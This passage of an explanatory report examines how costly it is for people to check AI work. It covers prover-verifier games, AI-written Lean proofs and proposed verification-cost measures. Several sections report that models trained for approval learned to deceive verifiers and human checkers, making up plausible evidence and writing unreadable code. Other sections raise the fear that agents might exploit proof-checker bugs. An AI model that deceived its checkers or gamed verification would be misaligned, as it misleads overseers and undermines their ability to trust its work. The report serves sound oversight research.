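A loss of that size is hard to make up through better checking. Of 100 problems, the more accurate model gets 20 wrong and the legible one gets 40 wrong. The legible model therefore leaves fewer errors in the finished work only if people miss its errors at less than half the rate they miss the other model's. It also leaves people more work to redo. If checkers caught every error and each redo took an hour, people would spend an average of 24 minutes per task redoing the legible model's work, compared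 with 12 for the other model. Checking the legible model's work would have to be more than 12 minutes faster per task to save any time.

Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the tax. The prover worked out the answer and explained it in the same text, so any pressure to write legibly also restricted how it could think. They also compared it with a model at its most accurate and least legible. Stopping that model's training earlier would have made it less accurate and more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The helpful prover may also have lost some accuracy because it shared its weights with the sneaky one.

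These are 2024 results on problems that current models rarely get wrong. They show that a tax can exist, but its size probably differs for today's models and for harder work.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve a problem and a second to turn the working into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tested this idea. They trained a solver only for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working. A sneaky version of the translator had access to the right answer and was meant to write a convincing case for a different one. As before, a small verifier learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

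This requires changing the definition of checkability. Kirchner and colleagues count a prover as complete only if all its solutions are correct. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept every correct solution. They add a separate condition called faithfulness, meaning that the rewritten solution has the same final answer as the solver's. They prove that an ideal version of their game leads to translators that are both faithful and checkable.

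The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as verifier. The test used 1,024 school maths problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system had almost no legibility tax. This was nearly guaranteed, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it.

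The last row probably exaggerates the advantage of separation. OpenAI's model lost a quarter of its correct answers, while Kim and Lee's version of the same game lost more than half. They changed the reinforcement learning method, the verifier's training and the prompts, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. Their prover also couldn't reason before writing its solution, which they give as another possible cause of the lost accuracy. A prover that could reason privately before writing a solution for the verifier might lose much less accuracy, even without a separate translator.

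Kim and Lee tested no human readers, and one of their examples shows why that matters. A librarian records 42 books borrowed on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that 42 books were borrowed on the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 on the second, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. Someone who judged only whether the answer followed from the last step would reject the right solution and accept the wrong one.

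The rewritten solutions became shorter and better structured over the rounds. But one sample can't show how often the translator drops a necessary step, and Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the flaw readers overlooked most.

### What the split leaves unsolved

Kim and Lee's solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator rewrites those wrong answers into tidy solutions too. Training penalizes convincing rewrites of wrong answers, but with the values Kim and Lee chose, a rewrite that the verifier scores above average loses at most about 1.7 points, while one that it scores below average always loses 2. The translator therefore never does better by letting a wrong answer look doubtful. No one has yet tested whether people can spot the errors in these rewrites, which is the most important question for verification cost.

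The rewritten argument also may not match how the solver found the answer. The prompt asks the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. For a maths problem this may do no harm, because a valid argument establishes the answer regardless of who thought of it. Van Dort and Heuss draw a similar distinction between correct and faithful citations.

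Having a separate translator write the justification matters more when the reader wants to know about the model as well as the answer. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a job applicant, and a translator writes a sensible justification based on the applicant's experience. A reader can check the applicant's experience, but not whether the model relied on their postcode. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which gives an account of the model's reasoning, from a legible solution, which lets someone check the result without knowing how the model reached it.

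Separating the solver from the translator also helps here. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's own working to look good could teach it to hide its intentions. If only the translator is trained to satisfy the verifier, the solver's working isn't subject to that pressure. Someone who needs to know how the solver reached its answer can then still look at the working, although it may be hard to read.

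### When approval is the only reward

Training rewards the sneaky prover for deceiving the verifier. Training can also unintentionally teach a model to deceive, if it rewards the model for convincing a checker regardless of whether the model is right.

Kirchner and colleagues tried this on purpose by rewarding a single prover only with the verifier's score. The prover usually learned to get high scores for wrong answers, and the researchers ended a round when its accuracy fell below 20%. They then trained the next verifier on the solutions that had fooled the last one. Over several rounds, the prover's accuracy took longer to collapse, and eventually it did not collapse at all during training against verifiers around a hundredth of the prover's size. People's accuracy on the solutions did not change significantly between rounds, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot. A verifier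 can thus become much harder to fool without the solutions becoming easier for people to check.

Developers often train chatbots in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects human checkers. One model was trained to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using one of two reward models. The first reward model had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the second from human judgments of arguments about the stories. Another model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

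The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program. The readers had three minutes to check each answer, and the students had ten minutes to check each program. Neither group knew whether an output was produced before or after the training. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted and the share of all their verdicts that were mistaken.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
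|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. The checkers used the full three minutes on stories both before and after training, and took slightly longer on programs after it (558 seconds against 540). Unlike the students who read highlighted reasoning, they accepted more errors without saving any time.

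The checkers' comments suggest how this happened. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more plausible evidence. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so checkers relied on running a few tests of their own. One of its programs passed all four tests a checker had written, but only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. These models became more accurate, and false acceptances rose much less. But on the stories, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing and left people unsure. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' result that training for correctness alone doesn't teach a model to explain its answers.

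### A dispute over the evidence

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious problems in the experiment's code. In training, the software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward only how good an argument sounded. The model had no way to learn to answer correctly, and in Chandna and colleagues' rerun the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and its short limit on program length could have encouraged dense code.

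They repeated the general-preferences setting, one of the three, with a newer model that could reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. When they withheld the missing information again, as in the original setup, accuracy stayed near chance but the exploitation did not return, so the original result may also depend on the older model. They did not repeat the tests on people.

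According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that realistic human evaluation involves cutting texts short and giving judges limited information. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the set-up as standard practice. The criticism greatly weakens the conclusion that ordinary training makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk is real and note that it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback.

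The finding that human checkers accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models is more robust. In the story tasks, the reward models scored answers without seeing the story, and a model that learned to get high scores from them became better at persuading people who had the story but only three minutes to read it.

### How readable reasoning models are

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before they answer. Developers train them largely on whether the final answer is right, the same reward that made solutions unreadable in OpenAI's experiment. Some researchers have therefore measured how useful the chain of thought is to anyone other than the model that wrote it.

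In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer beginnings of a larger model's working and asked them to finish the problem each time. They used the small models' average accuracy to measure how helpful the working was. They covered 12 openly available reasoning models on maths, science and logic questions. They also asked a small model to judge whether complete maths solutions were right. The last column gives its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong solutions it found with the share of solutions it marked wrong that were in fact wrong. A perfect score is 1.

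| Model | Accuracy | Helpfulness rank, out of 12 | Small model's F1 on natural maths errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th | 0.63 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.85 |

Across all 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to produce less helpful working, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). Of the four most accurate models, the two from OpenAI rank near the bottom for helpfulness and the other two rank near the top, so a model can be fairly accurate and still produce useful working. A small model was better at catching errors in maths when the working was more helpful. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, probably because a small model lacks the facts it needs.

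The working that most helped a small model was usually the longest, so it would take a person longer to read. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking averaged roughly 4,000 to 5,000 tokens per problem, or about 3,000 words, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read. Their working was also repetitive and often changed direction. Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, and they left out the leading commercial models because their developers show only summaries of the working.

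In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on each of four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions about dates and events, another model's summaries of that reasoning, its explanations of that reasoning, and short, correct reasoning generated by a program. They also asked 100 online participants, 25 for each kind, to rate five examples.

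Training on DeepSeek-R1's working produced the most accurate small model in three of four cases, but people found that working the hardest to follow. They rated their ability to follow each step at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's reasoning, and rated the working much more mentally demanding. The program's reasoning was the easiest to read and among the least useful for training. The results suggest that a developer who replaced the raw working with something more readable would usually have got a weaker model.

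They also support giving people a separate, readable version, as Kim and Lee do. But ratings of how clear a text seems are a poor measure of whether people can check it. Each participant saw only one kind of text, so those who rated the summaries as free of major gaps had no originals to compare them with. The researchers had also kept only reasoning that led to the right answer, so the ratings cannot show whether a summary would have helped anyone notice a mistake.

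### Evidence that helpful reasoning can raise accuracy

Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and legibility may exist partly because developers have not trained for both. One experiment supports this. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They cut off its reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gave the beginning to a smaller model that did not change during training. The larger model earned a reward if the smaller one then reached the right answer. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the larger model's own correct answer.

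| Test | Before training | Trained on correct answers only | Also rewarded for helping the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |

The extra reward improved accuracy on all four tests, although the gains on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 were under one percentage point. On MATH-500, the model matched the accuracy of ordinary training in about 40% of the steps. Training a model to write reasoning that a weaker model can use does not have to lower its accuracy, at least for a small model on maths.

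Lee and colleagues' training asks for less than checkability, because the smaller model only has to continue from a good start and has the same goal as the larger one. A checker must also notice when the start is bad, and Lee and colleagues trained no sneaky model to produce convincing wrong reasoning. OpenAI's helpful prover shared its weights with such a model and faced a verifier that became harder to convince each round. Under those conditions it showed a "legibility tax", a loss of accuracy from being trained to be easy to check. Adding a sneaky model to Lee and colleagues' training, and then timing people as they check the results, would show how much of the tax comes from the need to resist deception.

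## Case reports of checking AI-written proofs

Developers can make a model's work easier to check by training it to write for a weaker reader, or by having it write a formal proof, which a program can check. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released formal proofs of famous conjectures and of security properties of software, and mathematicians published records of how they checked some of them. The records mostly give dates and machine times rather than the hours people spent, so they can't be used to calculate human verification cost. They do show which parts of the work a program did and which parts people still had to do.

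### What a proof checker leaves to people

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that passes an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The check has so many steps that people leave it to a computer. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does it. Once the kernel accepts a proof, nobody needs to check whether each step follows from the one before.

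Someone still has to check what the proof establishes. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The harm is limited in this case because Lean would reject any proof of the statement. A statement that is mistakenly too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of a trivial theorem just as it would a proof of the intended one.

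Buzzard lists four questions to ask before relying on a program's check of a proof. Eight days after he posted them, the Lean community had to answer them for the Riemann hypothesis.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem people mean? | Experts had already vetted the statement | People |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result | Computers |
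| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the two | Computers |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several independent checkers accepted it | Computers |

How much work the first question takes depends on how many of the definitions people have already checked. Human experts have reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. For theorems that need other definitions, the statement alone can be very long. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Checking them at one minute per line would take 93 hours. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to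 have checked all of them carefully, and he considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence against errors in the definitions that would make the theorem false, but not against errors that would make it too easy to prove.

### One day to certify 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper explaining the argument.

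The statement was easy to check because other people had written it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, 16 months before the proof, so experts could judge it before anyone had a proof that depended on it.

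The release also proved statements about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to describe primes in arithmetic progressions. Its author had written three of those statements, so they needed a fresh reading. *The Twenty Lines*, a web page by Artificial Wasteland, removes their clauses one at a time to show what each is for. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. With "at least 0" they would have been false, because some zeros have a real part of exactly 0. A person has to do this sort of reading, but here it covered about twenty lines out of 17 million.

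Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the machine checks he ran at MIT on the day of the release.

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | All accepted | About 18:17 |
| nanoda, an independently written checker | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads | 19:05 |
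| con-leche, another independent checker | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, a third | All files accepted | About 21:55 |

Older versions of two checkers stopped because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. None of these failures meant that the proof was wrong, but someone had to work that out.

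Sutherland also listed the assumptions on which the theorems depend. Lean lets an author declare any statement an axiom, which it then accepts without proof, so a proof can compile and still assume its conclusion. Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result from a separate run at the University of Waterloo and explained why the formal statements match the hypotheses.

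Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company that had produced the proof. Catalini and colleagues' worry about AI checkers that share the author's blind spots applies less here, because the verdicts came from ordinary programs that anyone can rerun. Sutherland posted the files and commands needed to rerun them, which takes roughly 100 GB of memory. Hardware can still be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a bigger one.

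On 21 November, less than a day after Sutherland's compilation finished, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The certificate also covers the possibility of a bug in Lean. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that AI models had become good at finding such bugs, and that some people began to fear an AI agent would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked. In response, he built the checker con-leche, which comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. The communities also ran their checkers on an exported copy of the proof that contains no runnable code, because compiling a stranger's Lean files runs the stranger's code.

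On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 the length of the original. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed all of his checks, the longest of which took five hours with six kernels. Because the five statements were identical to the earlier ones, nobody had to work out their meaning again. Once people have read a specification, programs can check any number of proofs against it.

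This verification cost is unusually low for such an important result, but the case isn't typical. Dozens of people volunteered computers and time because the theorem was famous, and their total hours are probably far more than an ordinary result would attract.

### Certified before anyone understood it

Alpöge's short announcement sketched the argument, but experts could not follow it. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". The announcement put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person would need about five working years to read it.

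How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and people who use those theorems needed to know only that the hypothesis is true, so they could rely on it from 21 November. A mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to understand it, and the certificate does not help with that.

Mathematicians started on the second task at once, with uneven progress. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with three companies' AI tools. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that also leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. *The architecture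 of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated map of the proof in 14 components, and two of its implications have passed a separate check. It also identifies the bound on primes as the difficult part. All three explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from a hard estimate, but still rely on the Lean code for the estimate.

Holtz could work from Sernau's shorter proof. Shortening a proof after finding it is like the separate rewriting step that Kim and Lee used to avoid a legibility tax, but here a program confirmed that the rewritten version proved the same theorems.

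Other mathematicians had already begun to build on the method. On 29 November, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended it to a larger family of functions. The paper comes with Lean code, but the code proves only that the main theorems follow from three published results, which it assumes. Those results may well be right, but "formalized in Lean" is a weaker guarantee here than for Alpöge's proof, and readers learn this from the last sentence of the abstract, not from the checker.

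*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival 940-page draft proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written by hand. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. For a prose proof of that length, people have to judge both the proof and each reported problem, without a final check like the one the Lean kernel provides.

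Proofs have long served as evidence that their authors understood something new. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that mathematicians should now give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", separately from the proof. There is demand for such explanations. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

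### A committee for Yang–Mills

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

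The Riemann hypothesis needed no such committee. One plausible reason is that the zeta function has a standard definition, whereas deciding what it means for a quantum theory to exist takes a good deal of judgment. The prize problem asks for a theory that satisfies axioms from mathematical physics, and someone has to confirm that the formal definitions express those axioms. A reader also has to notice which half of the problem the theorem covers, because the proof checker does not verify this.

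It also can't show whose ideas a proof uses. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's objection that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on. Poor credit doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, but it probably makes the proof slower to understand, because citations help readers find the familiar parts of an argument and concentrate on the new ones.

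Readers may also not know who will answer their questions about a proof. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI put no human names on the results it released that day, and that Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Traditionally, the author of a proof takes responsibility for mistakes and explains the parts that readers find unclear. Hexagon, the preprint server that carries Axiom Math's paper, requires a person to take responsibility for each submission and to disclose how much of it they understand. That disclosure could save readers time by showing whether there is anyone to ask.

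### Five pages that people could read

AI also produces short, readable proofs. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. A Hilbert space generalizes ordinary three-dimensional space, and the problem is roughly whether every well-behaved transformation of it leaves some smaller part of it in place. The paper constructs a transformation that leaves no such part in place.

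*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument of an AI-written proof and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The checkers would catch a faulty step that a reader can miss, but they can accept a theorem that differs from the one in the paper. A reader who knows the problem would probably notice that difference. Because the readers worked for the company that produced the proof, the formal version matters more here than it would after an outside review.

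Unlike the Riemann proof, this five-page proof is short enough for specialists to check themselves, and they learn the construction as they do. Both proofs passed a proof checker, so a score based only on that would not distinguish them.

### Proofs about software

The same division of work applies to programs. The specification is a statement of what the program must or must never do, and the proof shows that the code meets it on every input the specification covers.

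In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that it found. Anthropic (2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison shows how quickly the effort of writing proofs is falling, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code meets a full specification of its behaviour. One of Claude's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a serious class of bugs within those limits, but doesn't show that the library computes the right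 answers.

Someone who wants to rely on such a proof has to read those conditions and compare them with how they use the library. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to write, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the assumptions and the mathematical model of the program. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalize the code of a software toolkit and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but deny that the exercise showed the code to be correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this part of the work remaining hard. But Buzzard makes the same point about mathematics, and software has the added difficulty that the formal model may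 not match the running program.

### The verification burden ratio

An engineer who works on formal proofs has proposed a standard way to report the effort they take, called the verification burden. It is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it and getting it through basic tests. By the engineer's figures, people spent about 4 person-years writing seL4 and 20 proving it correct, which gives a burden of 5. For an AI agent, effort can be measured in tokens, so an agent that uses 100 tokens to write a function and 1,000 to prove it correct has a burden of 10.

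The proposer wants every project that uses AI to prove programs correct to publish the following.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Implementation cost | Tokens or money the agent spends to write a program that passes basic tests |
| Proof cost | Tokens the agent spends to reach a correct proof, including repairs to failed attempts |
| Burden ratio | Proof cost divided by implementation cost |
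| Spread | Confidence interval or variance across tasks; for a single headline figure, the median with its range |
| Task details | Programming language, style of specification, proof assistant, degree of automation, model, tools, and the rule for stopping |

The proposer expects the ratio to differ by a factor of 3 to 10 between problems in the same area and by 10 to 100 between areas, so the spread matters. These are guesses from experience with small examples. The figures would help anyone who plans to protect a system by demanding proofs of AI-written code, since the plan fails if the proofs require too many resources.

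The ratio of proof effort to writing effort can mislead when both are falling. If AI cut the effort of writing seL4 to a tenth and the effort of proving it to a fifth, the writing would take 0.4 person-years and the proof 4. The burden would double to 10, although the total would have fallen from 24 person-years to 4.4. Publishing both figures, as the table requires, avoids this.

The ratio also leaves out verification cost. It counts the work of writing a proof, which an AI can do, but not the time someone spends reading the specification and its assumptions. Claude's proofs could have a burden close to zero and still be useless to a customer who needs an hour to find out that the guarantee excludes programs like theirs. To account for verification, a project would have to add the minutes a competent reader takes to understand what it proved and the mistakes such readers make.

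### Theorems that attract fewer volunteers

The four cases are selected successes, because AI companies announce the proofs that worked and people write about the most famous of them. The cases therefore don't show how often attempts fail or formal statements turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers gives a slightly better idea of ordinary results. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these, about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper.

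OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, so these are not errors. But a reader who looked only at whether a paper came with Lean code would accept 38 main theorems that no program had checked. Buzzard has no reason to think the other proofs would fail his tests, but nobody had yet run the tests on many of them. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a formal proof would have exposed.

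These cases all come from mathematics and software, where someone can state exactly what counts as correct. A market report or medical summary has no such statement for the kernel to check it against. A formal proof could cover a calculation in the report, but a person would still have to check the input figures.

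## Proposals for a standard measure of verification cost

Human checking has no standard like Lean's kernel, which gives the same verdict on a proof no matter who runs it. The research groups that have timed human checking chose their own tasks, checkers and scoring, so their figures can't show whether one model's work is easier to check than another's, or whether AI work is getting easier to check over time. A few groups have proposed measures that others could repeat.

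### What evaluators publish now

A study by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% of 86 AI agent systems in use relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Yet no benchmark, standards body or evaluator appears to regularly publish how long checking takes. GDPval comes closest, with a figure of 109 minutes for expert review, but Patwardhan and colleagues used the same figure for every model.

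Other published figures are related to verification cost but do not measure it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports how long models take to do each task on AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of long office projects, and gives about 23 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8. Amplifying, which tracks public code on GitHub, found that people had reviewed 45.5% of 268 merged agent-written pull requests in its sample of more established projects. It reports how long changes took to merge, but not how long reviewers spent on them.

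*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the price of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.20. The formula leaves out the work of checking which attempts succeeded. If someone who earns $60 an hour needs five minutes to check each attempt, including that work raises the figure to ($0.10 + $5) / 0.5 = $10.20, of which $10 is for checking.

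Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies keep two records of their research work. Software on researchers' computers would log the share of their time spent reviewing AI outputs. For a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, the company would also record whether a person reviewed each one, what defects were found, and whether they were found during review, after it, or only once the work was in use. Together, the records would measure review time and the errors that reviewers miss in real work, which laboratory tests can't reproduce. But employees may object to the monitoring, the software can't detect someone thinking away from the screen, and companies may disagree about what counts as a defect or a review. Chan and colleagues consider the defect record the most laborious of their oversight measures for companies.

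The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, already covers staff proficiency, training and oversight processes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes linking those activities to tests of what people can detect.

### Four measures on one workload

Suppose a company compares two systems on the same kind of task. System C is wrong 4% of the time, and its errors are subtle, so a checker takes 12 minutes on average to find one. System D is wrong 12% of the time, and a checker takes 3 minutes on average to find an error. The chance of finding an error follows the search formula in Lijo's model, and checkers never reject a correct output. Writing the request and waiting take 3 minutes with C and 14 with D, and repairing an error takes 20 minutes with either. C's confidence ratings are no better than guesses, but the 30% of D's outputs with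 the lowest confidence ratings contain 11 of every 12 of its errors.

| Measure | System C | System D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time that brings escaped errors down to 1% | 16.6 min | 7.5 min | D |
| Correct verdicts within 2 minutes | 96.6% | 93.8% | C |
| Whole-job time and escaped errors, if people check for 8 minutes | 11.4 min, 2.1% | 24.2 min, 0.8% | Depends on the harm an error does |
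| Share of outputs to review to keep errors within 1% | 75% | 30% | D |

The first measure is the closest to what a careful employer pays for, but it is hard to run because checkers cannot know when only 1% of the errors remain. An experimenter has to test several time limits and estimate which one leaves 1%. The choice of average also matters. If nine checks take 5 minutes each and the tenth takes 95, the median is 5 minutes and the mean is 14. The median describes a typical check, but the employer's total cost depends on the mean.

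A test with a fixed time limit is easy to run, but the choice of limit can determine which system ranks higher. C is ahead for any limit under about 4.4 minutes, because checkers find few errors in that time and C makes fewer errors than D. With 10 minutes, D is ahead by 99.6% to 98.3%. The mix of correct and incorrect outputs can also reverse the ranking. If experimenters made half of the outputs wrong, as several have, checkers would be right after two minutes on 74% of D's outputs and 58% of C's.

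In a whole-job trial, people decide how long to check, and they may not know how the systems differ. If they spend 8 minutes on everything, C saves 12.8 minutes per task but lets through 1.2 more errors per hundred tasks. By the break-even calculation, C is the better choice unless an escaped error wastes more than about 17.5 hours. C does well mostly because people wait less for it, and a test of checking alone would not measure waiting time.

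The last row assumes that reviewers find every error in the outputs they examine. Reviewers who spent 8 minutes per output would miss about half of C's errors, so even if they examined every output, 2.1% of outputs would have undetected errors.

A standard could include the measurements behind these rows instead of choosing one row: how often the system is wrong, what share of errors checkers miss after checking for two or three lengths of time, and how well the confidence ratings pick out the errors. Buyers could then calculate the measure that fits their work.

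### Reviewing only part of the output

Ahuja's tests on financial documents measured the share of items that people must review. The tests covered three set-ups: a plain one, one that required citations and confidence ratings, and one in which the model also checked its own work in a second pass. Ahuja used half of the cases to find the confidence level above which a reviewer could skip items and leave no more than 1% of them wrong, then applied that level to the other half. For comparison, Ahuja chose another level knowing which items were wrong.

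| Set-up | Share to review, with hindsight | Share to review, set in advance | Configurations that stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and confidence | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 |

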